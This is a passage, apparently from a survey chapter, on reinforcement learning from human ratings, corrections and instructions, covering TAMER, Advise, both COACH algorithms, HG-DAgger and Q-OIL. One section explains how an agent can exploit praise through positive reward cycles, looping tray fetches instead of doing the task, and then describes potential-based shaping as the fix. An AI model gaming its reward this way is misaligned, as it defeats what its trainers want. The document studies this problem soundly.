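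Unlike a score, a preference has no zero point, so "the second was better" can describe two good stacks or two bad ones. But the owner doesn't have to keep a scale in mind. A program can estimate a reward function from many such answers, using a statistical model of how people choose. According to Najar and Chetouani, researchers adopted preferences mainly as an alternative to inferring rewards from demonstrations, because the teacher doesn't have to demonstrate anything.

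The main difficulty with ratings is working out what they mean. If a robot's owner presses +1 as it fetches a tray, she might be rewarding a useful step, judging the whole plan to be sound, confirming that she would have done the same, or indicating that the robot did better than usual. Researchers have built learning algorithms on each of these interpretations.

### A rating as a reward

The most direct approach is to treat the owner's number as if the environment had produced it. If the task already has a reward R and the human reward is Rʰ, the agent learns from the sum:

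R′ = R + Rʰ

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can then do the rest. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted total that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ R′ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the new state and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Each estimate includes the value of what comes next, so a +1 for fetching the tray eventually raises the value of the actions that led to it, such as walking towards the sideboard.

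An agent that maximises a sum of ratings may find ways to collect them that its owner didn't intend. In the earlier example with four glasses, fetching the tray led to a discounted total of 3.24, and a +1 for fetching it raises that to 4.24. If the owner praises the robot every time it fetches the tray and does nothing when it puts the tray back, fetching and returning the tray forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26, so the robot does best if it never touches a glass. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and note that earlier researchers often ran into them.

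Extra rewards can't cause this problem if the designer gives each state a fixed number, its potential, and makes the extra reward for each move the discounted difference in potential. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Whatever the robot gains by fetching the tray, it loses by putting it back. A person who praises progress but overlooks setbacks doesn't give rewards of this form.

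### A rating as an immediate judgement

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. In their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a rating is a full verdict on an action, so the agent has nothing to add up. It learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the rating a person would give to action a in state s, and then picks the action with the highest prediction:

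a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s,a)

This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, which turns the problem into supervised learning from rated examples. A TAMER robot holding the tray has no reason to put it back, because it gives no weight to the +1 it could earn afterwards. Dorigo and Colombetti had set the discount factor to zero in 1994, and when Knox and Stone later compared several values, they found that zero worked better, as Najar and Chetouani report.

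People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react to an event, so when an agent acts many times a second, TAMER divides each rating among the agent's recent actions.

If the task also has its own reward, the designer must decide how to combine it with the predicted ratings, Ĥ. Knox and Stone proposed eight ways. One adds βĤ to the reward, where β is a weight that shrinks over time, and another adds it to Q, the estimate of long-term value. A third leaves Q unchanged and adds βĤ only when the agent chooses an action, so the ratings influence its choices but not what it has learned from rewards. In a fourth, the agent follows Ĥ with a certain probability and its own policy otherwise.

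### A rating as evidence about the policy

*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) traces a change in how researchers used ratings: they began by feeding them in as rewards, and later found it more efficient to use them as information about which action to choose. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, made this explicit with an algorithm called Advise, which uses ratings as "direct labels on the policy". From the ratings it estimates π_F, the probability that each action is the one the teacher considers right. From the task's rewards it derives a second policy, π_R, and it multiplies the two:

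π ∝ π_R × π_F

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. If nobody has rated anything in a state, π_F is the same for every action, and the rewards alone determine the action probabilities. As ratings accumulate, π_F becomes less uniform and outweighs a weak preference in π_R. In the comparison that Najar and Chetouani cite, Advise outperformed three of Knox and Stone's methods.

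MacGlashan and colleagues also let ratings change the policy directly, but they interpret each one relative to what the agent currently does. Their model of a rating is the advantage of an action:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the agent's usual behaviour, so the advantage is positive when an action is better than that. Suppose the robot fetches the tray with probability 0.3, for a total of 3.24, and otherwise carries the glasses by hand, for a total of 3.00. V(s) is then 3.07, so fetching the tray has an advantage of 0.17 and carrying the glasses by hand has an advantage of −0.07. Once the robot fetches the tray nine times in ten, V(s) rises to 3.22 and the advantages fall to 0.02 and −0.22.

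An owner who rated in this way would praise the robot less and less for using the tray as it did so more often. She might also praise it for carrying glasses by hand when it normally leaves them on the table, but later criticise the same action as a step backwards once it normally uses the tray.

The resulting algorithm is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. If w stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy and f for the rating, the update is

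w ← w + α f ∇ ln π(a|s)

Changing w in the direction of the gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) makes action a more likely. A positive rating moves w in that direction, a negative rating moves it in the opposite direction, and no rating leaves it unchanged.

### The same +1 under four rules

An invented example shows how far the methods diverge. The robot stands before four glasses and fetches the tray with probability 0.3 or picks up a glass with probability 0.7. This time it fetches the tray, and the owner gives +1. The learning rate is 0.5. For Advise, the designer assumes that exactly one action is right and that the owner's ratings are correct 80 percent of the time. The TAMER robot has no earlier ratings, so it starts without a preference.

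| Method | What the +1 changes | Chance of fetching the tray next time |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, rating as reward | The estimated total after fetching the tray rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.41 |
| TAMER | The predicted rating for fetching the tray rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Advise | The odds in favour of the tray become four times as high | 0.63 |
| COACH | The policy shifts directly towards the tray | 0.46 |

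The Q-learning figure is based on a starting estimate of 0.85 for picking up a glass and the usual exponential formula for turning estimates into probabilities. Other settings would give other numbers, but the robots would still differ in how they respond to further ratings. A second +1 raises the Advise robot's probability to 0.87, because Advise treats each rating as independent evidence. The TAMER robot's prediction levels off at 1. The COACH robot's steps shrink as it becomes more likely to fetch the tray, and at a probability of 0.95 another +1 adds only about 0.002. Only the Q-learning robot passes the +1 back to the choices that led to the tray, although a designer can also make COACH spread a rating over recent actions.

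A weak positive rating after strong ones can have opposite effects under TAMER and COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Under TAMER, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large reward. They then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. The small reward had lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the predicted rating for moving. Under COACH, any positive rating for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so.

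In the same study, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. The result shows what COACH can do with a suitable teacher, but is limited evidence of how well ordinary people could train it.

### Whether ratings depend on the agent's current behaviour

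COACH makes sense only if people rate an action relative to what the agent has been doing. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could also explain that. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would praise or criticize the same action depending on what the agent had done before.

People were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging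 from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

The researchers fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two runs it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third run every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared how the groups rated the first step of the third run, which was identical for all of them.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
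|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. Ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness can't easily explain a change from praise to criticism, though participants may have responded to the labels "bad" and "good" as well as to the dog's behaviour.

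The results fit the general idea better than they fit the advantage formula. An action that an agent always takes has an advantage of zero, so the alright dog should have received neutral ratings for repeating itself, but its ratings were the lowest. Participants may have compared the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes feedback in roughly this way, as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the trainer's desired policy.

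A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of rating a person will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, therefore looked for an algorithm that works with three: the immediate reward for a step, a mark of 1 or 0 for whether the step matches the trainer's policy, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, one direction gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and the other gives 10 and then nothing. The first direction is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH would choose it whatever γ was. Their variant, E-COACH, corrects this by giving later updates less weight, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of rating.

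Shah and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 100 squares, with a program supplying the ratings. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of rating. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards because it considered only the next step. It also had difficulty with advantages, although it has handled them well in other experiments. Shah and colleagues argue that Q-learning can succeed with marks of 1 and 0, despite the problem with the tray, because an agent following the trainer's policy earns 1 at every step and would earn less by departing from it. This assumes that the marks never stop. In a task that ends when the table is clear, an agent could in principle earn more by alternating right and wrong steps than by finishing. Shah and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually rate steps by their immediate reward.

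### Turning ratings into preferences

If people's standards change as they watch an agent, their ratings are harder for a program to predict. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, address this by converting ratings into preferences. They built on GUIDE, a method they had helped to develop in 2024. In GUIDE, a person watches an agent and continuously rates it between −1 and 1. GUIDE fits a model to those ratings and uses it to keep training the agent after the person has left.

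Its dataset contains ratings from 50 people on three video games: a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person rated the bowling agent for five minutes and the other two for ten minutes each. Ji and Chen found that nearly identical clips from different times often received very different ratings. They think this is because people's standards shift, so that they reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. Inattention could produce much the same pattern, and their plots don't separate the two explanations.

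Pref-GUIDE converts ratings into preferences by comparing only ratings given close together. Ten consecutive ratings cover five seconds and yield 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. Suppose a person rates two actions 0.6 and 0.2 early on, and the same two −0.1 and −0.5 after becoming stricter. A model fitted to the raw ratings has to reconcile two different values for each action, but both comparisons favour the same action. The conversion discards the overall level of the ratings, so five seconds of bad behaviour can produce the same preferences as five seconds of good behaviour.

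Ji and Chen tested the method by continuing to train the agents without a person, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. When the ratings came from the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, converted ratings produced better agents than raw ones in all three games. With all 50 people, converted ratings did slightly worse than raw ones in the treasure hunt. They then labeled each pair with the average vote of the 50 individual models. Agents trained this way did best overall, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek they beat agents trained with expert-designed rewards. Comparing ratings from any time instead of only within five seconds made the results worse, as did leaving out ties.

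Nobody in this study stated a preference, so the comparisons that trained one agent came from the same button presses that trained another as scores. Surveys that classify methods by mechanism separate some that a classification by message would group together. Of the twelve families of methods in Bahrpeyma's survey, one covers interactive shaping by a person and another covers learning rewards from preferences. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes adding to the reward, replacing it, and guiding the agent by some means close to the reward. On these definitions, R + Rʰ is an addition, while a reward function learned entirely from preferences is a replacement. Advise and COACH presumably count as guidance, since their ratings act on the policy. A thumbs up could therefore belong to any of the three classes, depending on how the program that receives it uses it.

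### Finding the better action

However a program uses a rating, it still has to find the better action itself. Najar and Chetouani see this as the main limit of evaluative feedback, and note that people who can only give ratings also start using them to suggest what the agent should do next. They add that the search is easier than learning from rewards alone, because the agent can stop exploring once it tries the best action and receives a positive rating. The virtual dog experiment casts doubt on that, because people who had just watched the dog walk through the green squares gave the first step of the roundabout route a median rating of 24. A dog that stopped exploring at the first positive rating might never have found the shortest route.

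Relative ratings do guide the search, though. If the owner praises each improvement, the robot gets useful feedback long before it does anything she would call good. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this gives the learner a direction even when there are too many possible policies to search through.

The strongest argument for ratings is that people can often judge what they can't do or describe. Zhang and colleagues compare the human teacher to a coach who could never match a professional athlete but whose comments still improve the athlete's performance. A learner trained on ratings can discover behavior its teacher could not have demonstrated, while one that only copies demonstrations has a hard time surpassing the demonstrator.

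That advantage depends on the person being able to see how good an action is when they rate it. If the robot goes to get the tray and its owner thinks it has given up on the glasses, the owner gives a thumbs down. Under TAMER, Advise or COACH, the robot then becomes less likely to go for the tray, even though that was the better action.

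## Corrective feedback: saying what the agent should have done

An owner who wants the robot to use the tray can correct it instead of waiting for it to try the tray by chance. A correction must refer to behaviour she has observed and convey something about what would be better, even if only the direction of the change.

Some newer interfaces meet the first condition only if it is read broadly. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows the operator a preview of the robot's next motion in the real workspace, so the operator can take over before the robot carries it out. The robot hasn't done anything wrong yet, but the operator is responding to a specific plan, and the system stores the rejected plan with the motion that replaced it. It seems reasonable to call this a correction too, and to count a plan as observed behaviour once the teacher has seen it.

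Corrections take four main forms, which differ in how much they reveal:

- A direction of change, such as "further left", says which way to go but not how far.
- A replacement action, such as "you should have used the tray", says what to do in one situation.
- A corrected trajectory shows a whole stretch of better behaviour, as when the owner pushes the robot's arm onto a different path.
- An intervention also shows a stretch of behaviour, because the teacher takes control for a while. In addition, the moment she takes over is a clue to what she thought of the robot's behaviour up to then.

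Celemin and colleagues call a correction relative if it only improves on what the robot did, and absolute if the robot can treat it as the right answer. They class directions and pushes as relative, and interventions as absolute.

### Correcting by direction

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans) in 2015. Two years later, MacGlashan and colleagues gave the same acronym to their algorithm for learning from ratings. In this section, COACH means the corrective algorithm.

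COACH is for actions that consist of numbers, such as a position or a speed. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, set out its steps:

1. The robot observes the state and carries out the action a that its policy gives.
2. The teacher gives a signal h, which is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no correction.
3. If h is not 0, the program updates H, its prediction of the teacher's signal in that state.
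4. It then shifts the action in the direction of h. The size of the shift is |H| times e, a fixed error size chosen by the designer.

For a single state, the two updates are

H ← H + β(h − H)

a ← a + |H| · h · e

where β sets how fast the prediction changes. With many states, both the policy and H are weighted sums of features of the state, so a correction also affects similar states.

In an invented example, the gripper comes down 10 cm from the left edge of the table, and the cup is 3 cm from that edge. The error size e is 4 cm, β is 0.5, and H starts at 0.

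| Owner's signal | H after the signal | Shift | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Further left" | −0.50 | 2.00 cm left | 8.00 cm |
| "Further left" | −0.75 | 3.00 cm left | 5.00 cm |
| "Further left" | −0.88 | 3.50 cm left | 1.50 cm |
| "Further right" | 0.06 | 0.25 cm right | 1.75 cm |
| "Further right" | 0.53 | 2.13 cm right | 3.88 cm |
| "Further left" | −0.23 | 0.94 cm left | 2.94 cm |

The shifts grow while the owner keeps pointing the same way and shrink when she changes direction, since a change suggests that the gripper is close. After six signals the gripper is within a millimetre of the cup, and she has never had to estimate a distance. The fourth shift, at 0.25 cm, is almost too small to help. The version of COACH in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) adds a constant to |H|, and a constant of 0.1 would have raised that shift to 0.65 cm.

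Pérez-Dattari and colleagues worked on a later version that uses a neural network, so that a robot can learn from camera images. It replaces H with a memory of past corrections, each stored as a state and a target action, a + h · e. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that these targets are not the best actions, so old ones can lead the policy in the wrong direction. In the example, the first correction would store a target of 6 cm. If the program replayed that correction after the gripper had reached the cup, the gripper would move away again. The neural version therefore keeps only recent corrections.

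### Predicting the teacher's directions

With COACH, the policy changes only when the teacher gives a signal. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) instead uses directional corrections to train a neural network that can stand in for the teacher. The network predicts which way and how far to shift an action in a given state. The program applies the network repeatedly until the shifts become small. During reinforcement learning, the agent uses these adjusted actions in every second episode and explores by itself in the others.

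Schiavi and colleagues tested this on two tasks with rare rewards. In a simulated billiards game, the agent chose the direction of each shot and earned 1 point whenever it pocketed a ball. In a navigation task, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal 5 to 15 metres away, with a reward of 10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The baselines were reinforcement learning without guidance, a simple rule (hit the closest ball, or walk towards the goal), right/wrong ratings, and demonstrations.

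| Source of guidance | Labels needed in billiards | Labels needed in navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 500 to 1,000 | 350 to 500 |
| Ratings | About five times as many | Almost ten times as many |
| Demonstrations | About as many | 50 to 100 |

In billiards, directions cut the number of training steps by about a third compared with no guidance. In navigation, the agent learned little without guidance. Demonstrations did so well there probably because walking straight towards the goal usually works, and a few examples can teach that.

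The advantage of directions over ratings is consistent with the eight-grip example. But a program supplied the labels in these comparisons, so the results show how useful consistent labels are, not how well people produce them. In a final experiment, the researchers chose the labels themselves from "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They collected 500 labels in under 40 minutes, and a real robot trained this way got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. They did not repeat this experiment with ratings or demonstrations.

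Directions also helped adjust a robot that had already learned its task. When the researchers rotated its distance sensor readings by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 percent, and 500 labels raised it to 82 percent. With about the same number of labels, they taught the robot to pass obstacles on a chosen side 96 percent of the time, up from 48 percent.

The method lowered the robot's success rate in an unfamiliar building with doorways and narrow corridors. The robot succeeded 68 percent of the time before any corrections, 65 percent when corrections could turn it by up to 60 degrees, and 61 percent when they could turn it by up to 180. A path planner that could also turn the robot by up to 180 degrees succeeded 93 percent of the time, so better actions were available, but they were far from the ones the robot chose. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that their method suits local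 adjustments.

### Correcting a recorded run

Brenna Argall and colleagues developed advice-operators, which let a teacher correct a robot after it has finished a task. An advice-operator is a calculation that turns a recorded action into a better one. The robot records its states and actions during the task. The teacher then selects part of the recording on a screen and chooses an operator from a list. The program applies the operator to every action in that part and derives a new policy from the altered recording.

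If the robot moved a glass at 20, 30 and then 40 cm per second and its owner finds this too slow, she can choose the operator "accelerate", which Celemin and colleagues describe as multiplying the speed by 1.1. This changes the three actions to 22, 33 and 44 cm per second, so she has supplied three exact replacement actions without naming a number. "Stop" would have set all three to zero. In Celemin and colleagues' terms, "accelerate" is relative and "stop" is absolute, so a single list of operators can contain both kinds.

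According to Najar and Chetouani, advice-operators inspired COACH. The main difference is that COACH changes the policy during the run, so the teacher can see at once whether a correction helped and give another.

### Pushing the arm

When a person pushes a robot's arm, the robot could treat the push as a disturbance and return to its path, or treat it as information about what the person wants. In the second case, the robot assumes that the person prefers the path as changed by the push to the path it had planned. It then updates its estimate of the person's objective, meaning how much she cares about different features of a path, and plans again.

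Suppose the robot judges paths by their length in metres and by the number of seconds they spend near a vase. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features to get a cost, and picks the path with the lowest cost. If w is the list of weights and Φ the list of features, a simple update is

w ← w − α (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

The weights start at 1 for length and 0.1 for time near the vase. The planned path is 1 metre long and spends 2 seconds near the vase, so its penalty is 1.2. The owner pushes the arm onto a path of 1.2 metres that spends only half a second there. This path has a penalty of 1.25, so the robot hadn't chosen it. With α at 0.2, the weights become 0.96 and 0.4. The penalty is now 1.76 for the planned path and 1.35 for the pushed one, so the robot will keep away from the vase and might keep away from other vases too.

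The update also lowered the weight for length, although the owner doesn't prefer long paths. She accepted a detour to protect the vase, but one push doesn't show which of the changes she wanted. If she had pushed the arm because the glass was tilting, the robot would still have attributed the push to concern for the vase, because tilt isn't one of its features. Some researchers therefore have the robot estimate whether its features can explain a push before learning from it.

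*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that when a robot updates after every push, as in Losey and colleagues' method, the person sees immediately how it interpreted the correction. If the robot learns from several pushes together, she may not know which one changed its behaviour.

A push can also change the policy directly. Celemin and colleagues describe a method in which tactile sensors on a humanoid robot measure the push, and the program either adds the corrected movements to its training data or replaces old movements with them.

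### Taking over from the robot

DAgger, the method that collects demonstrations for states the learner has reached, requires a correct action for every state. A robot may choose many actions a second, and a person can't label them all reliably. Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, lets the person decide when to help:

1. The robot follows its current policy while a person watches.
2. When it drifts away from the desired behaviour, she takes control and steers it back.
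3. The program adds the states and her actions during the takeover to its training data.
4. It retrains the policy on all the data, treating each of her actions as the right one for its state.

The process then repeats with the new policy. It gives the robot examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which full demonstrations by a skilled person rarely contain. Celemin and colleagues report that HG-DAgger did better in simulated and real driving than both DAgger and ordinary learning from demonstrations.

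### Whether the original action was wrong

Najar and Chetouani say that a correction implies that the action was wrong, and some algorithms assume this. In one that Waytowich and colleagues describe, the agent receives a negative reward when a person blocks its action and supplies another. But an agent can't tell from the correction alone how bad its action was. For example, a football coach who says "a bit harder" may be improving a kick that was already good.

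What an intervention implies about the agent's action depends on how much error the person tolerates. *RLIF* (2023) models an expert who may intervene whenever the agent's action is worse than the expert's own by more than a threshold δ. If δ is small, an intervention may mean only that the action was slightly worse than the expert's, while if δ is large, it means the action was much worse.

Recent evidence suggests that people often respond to a robot's recent progress rather than to a single action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded about 200,000 steps as eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They judged the robot's actions using values from a separately trained policy. The robot's current action was about as close in value to the best action when people intervened as when they didn't, but before interventions its progress had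 stalled or reversed. An algorithm that penalises only the last action before a takeover may therefore often penalise the wrong one.

The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that intervenes when progress over several steps falls below a threshold. It ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. Simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random matched the human ranking less closely. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only six algorithms to rank.

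A larger set of corrections supports the same conclusion. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a real robot arm as it moved objects. They tested several assumptions about how people's opinion of the robot changes before they intervene. A model that assumes a steady decline best predicted when people would step in, with an average error of just under a second. Five of the six models they compared predicted worse when the researchers shuffled the preceding moments, so the order of events mattered as well as how good or bad each moment was.

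### Whether the replacement is the best action

HG-DAgger treats the person's action as the right answer, while COACH assumes only that a correction is an improvement, which is safer. Wang and Fitzgerald also assume only that the corrected motion is better than the robot's original motion. By comparing the two moment by moment, they could infer the intended goal position well.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's actions during interventions scored lower than both the reference policy's actions and people's complete demonstrations. In the same states, the policy the robot eventually learned tended to choose different actions with higher estimated values. People and robot both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time, so the researchers think they often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person who takes over can't see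 which solution the robot was heading for, and if the robot copies her exactly, it may mix the two.

Their algorithm, Q-OIL, therefore uses interventions as suggestions about where to explore. It adds a bonus to the reward for each step under human control, and task rewards determine in the long run whether those steps were worth imitating. The bonus could create a loop like those that ratings can cause, because the actions that led to the intervention would also gain value and the robot could learn to get stuck. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates. The one that guides the robot's choices includes the bonus but takes the value of later states from the other, which includes only task rewards, so the bonus stays with the steps that the person controlled.

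When four people supervised two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did better than five other methods, including HG-DAgger, which relied too much on copying. On three tasks with a real robot arm, its success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30 percent less human effort. Only one person supervised the training on the real arm, so those figures may not hold for other teachers.

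### What silence means

HG-DAgger makes no use of a supervisor's silence, because it learns only from the steps under human control. Spencer and colleagues (2020) do use it in a method called Expert Intervention Learning. They divide a run into three kinds of steps:

- Steps the supervisor allowed were good enough.
- Steps just before a takeover were bad.
- Steps during the takeover show what the supervisor would do.

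The learner's value function must match these judgements by placing acceptable actions on one side of a threshold and bad ones on the other. Celemin and colleagues report that the method produced safer and more desirable driving than HG-DAgger on a miniature car that chose between 64 manoeuvres.

When a person doesn't correct a robot, her silence probably means only that the action was good enough. An owner who lets the robot carry glasses one by one may still think a tray would have been better. If the robot treated her silence as full approval, it would learn to keep doing something she merely tolerates.

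The boundary between the good-enough steps and the bad ones is hard to place. *OopsieRecover* (2026) treats a fixed number of steps before each takeover as evidence of the failure. If people wait until progress has stalled, as in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, a short window will miss the original mistake, and the mistake will be counted as acceptable. The steps before a takeover are still useful, though. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compared two programs that learned to detect when a robot needs correcting. The one trained on moments when a person was already in control detected nothing in ten new runs by the robot alone, while the one trained on the moments just before people took over responded in all ten.

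Whether a supervisor intervenes also depends on what she expects the robot to do. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) learns from both the presence and the absence of interventions, using a model that includes the person's prediction of what the robot will do. She might leave a clumsy movement alone because she expects the robot to recover, or stop a harmless one because she doesn't trust the robot. She might also stay silent because she doesn't know how to do better. For that reason, one method that Celemin and colleagues describe lets the teacher rate the parts of a run she hasn't corrected. If the robot decides when to hand over control, as in methods that ask for help when the robot is uncertain, a person who waits to be asked reveals nothing by staying silent.

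### What corrections require

Celemin and colleagues rank the teacher's task from easiest to hardest as stating a preference, rating, giving a direction, and demonstrating the right action. To give a direction, the teacher has to know how a change would affect the result, for example that less power slows a boat down, but she doesn't have to be able to steer the boat. In several experiments, robots trained with COACH became better at the task than their teachers. However, directions only work for actions that vary along a scale, which excludes choices such as whether to use a tray.

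Teachers can undo a mistaken correction more easily than a mistaken rating. After a wrong "further left", the teacher can say "further right", whereas after a mistaken thumbs down the robot may need many more ratings before it tries the action again. But in methods like HG-DAgger, a mistaken takeover usually stays in the training data, so the teacher has to add enough good examples to outweigh it.

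The designer has to translate the teacher's signals into the robot's actions. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues trained a small car whose actions were the speeds of its two wheels. Few people think about driving in those terms, so the researchers let the teacher correct forward speed and turning, and a program converted these corrections into wheel speeds. Another method lets people correct the resulting state, such as the position of a robot arm, and learns which action would produce it. In a user study that Celemin and colleagues cite, correcting states this way reduced the teachers' workload.

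The translation becomes harder as the number of controls grows. In the neural version of COACH, described in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), each action dimension has its own correction signal, so an arm with seven joints would need seven. But people may not correct all seven joints independently. In three tasks with a seven-joint arm, *When, Where, and What to Correct* found that two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96 percent of the corrections, measured by their squared size. Two or three controls might therefore be enough for similar tasks, although the designer would first have to record some corrections to find out which combinations matter.

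## Instructive feedback: saying what to do or what to aim for

An instruction, unlike a correction, can come before the robot has acted or shown what it plans to do. Something the owner saw may have prompted her to say "use the tray", but the robot can understand her without looking back at what it did.

### What an instruction fixes

Instructions differ in how much they narrow the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has five possible actions at each of four steps, which makes 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences.

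| What the owner says | Form | What it fixes | Sequences left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Start with the tray or the trolley" | Guidance in the narrow sense | A short list for the next action | 250 |
| "Fetch the tray" | Low-level instruction | The next action | 125 |
| "Fetch the tray, load it, carry it over, unload it" | Plan | Every action | 1 |
| "Get the glasses into the cupboard" | Goal, or high-level instruction | The result | Depends on the kitchen |
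| "Never stack the glasses" | Constraint | One action to avoid at every step | 256 |

An if-then rule, such as "if there are more than three glasses, use the tray", fixes an action whenever its condition holds, and only then. The constraint leaves about as many sequences open as the short list does, but it still applies to tomorrow's table, when the short list is out of date. The plan fixes every step and is the most easily disrupted, since it fails if someone has moved the tray. The goal still applies in that case, but the robot has to know enough about the kitchen to work out which sequences reach it.

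### Commands as multi-step actions

Najar and Chetouani equate carrying out a high-level instruction with performing an option, which in reinforcement learning is an action that takes several steps. They trace the concept to a 1999 paper by Sutton and colleagues. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. A robot told to "get the glasses into the cupboard" could start whenever there are glasses on the table, follow its policy for carrying them, and stop when none are left.

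The agent can then compare options as it compares single actions. It adds the discounted rewards it collects during an option to γᵏ times the value of the state where the option ends, where k is the number of steps the option lasts. In the earlier example with four glasses and γ = 0.9, using the tray took three steps and earned 3.24, while carrying the glasses by hand took seven and earned 3.00. The value of whatever the robot does next is discounted to 0.9³ = 73 percent after using the tray but to 48 percent after carrying the glasses by hand, so the tray's advantage grows if more work is waiting.

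An option helps only if the robot already has a policy for reaching the goal. Otherwise, the robot has to learn or plan one.

### Following advice without changing the policy

The simplest way to use an instruction is to obey it once, which Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing. The advice changes what the agent does now but none of its stored estimates, so the agent learns only from what happens afterwards.

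This can be slow. Suppose a robot that uses Q-learning starts with every estimate at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.5. Its owner tells it to fetch the tray, load it and deliver the four glasses. After the first run, only delivering has a positive estimate, which is 2. Loading reaches 0.9 in the second run, and fetching the tray reaches 0.41 in the third. If she stops after two runs, the robot's estimates still give it no reason to fetch the tray. But if her advice is bad, the robot learns from the poor results and doesn't store the advice itself.

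Other methods act on the estimates directly. Clouse and Utgoff gave the agent a positive reward for the advised action. Kuhlmann and colleagues added an "advice unit" that raised or lowered an action's value by a constant whenever a rule's condition held. With a constant of 0.5, the robot would favour the tray immediately. But it would also favour a bad action for as long as the rule stayed active, unless the rewards outweighed the constant.

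People seem to want a way to give guidance as well as ratings. In experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal that Najar and Chetouani cite, agents learned significantly better when their teachers could give both.

### Blending the agent's action with the teacher's

When actions are numbers, the agent can treat the advised action as a target and move its policy towards it. Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, combine this with learning from rewards. At each step the agent's policy proposes an action aᴬ, random variation turns it into an exploratory action aᴱ, and a supervisor proposes aˢ. The robot carries out a mixture:

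a = k aᴱ + (1 − k) aˢ

The number k, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's autonomy. It also sets how the agent learns. If w stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the update is

w ← w + α [ k δ (aᴱ − aᴬ) + (1 − k)(aˢ − aᴬ) ] ∇πᴬ(s)

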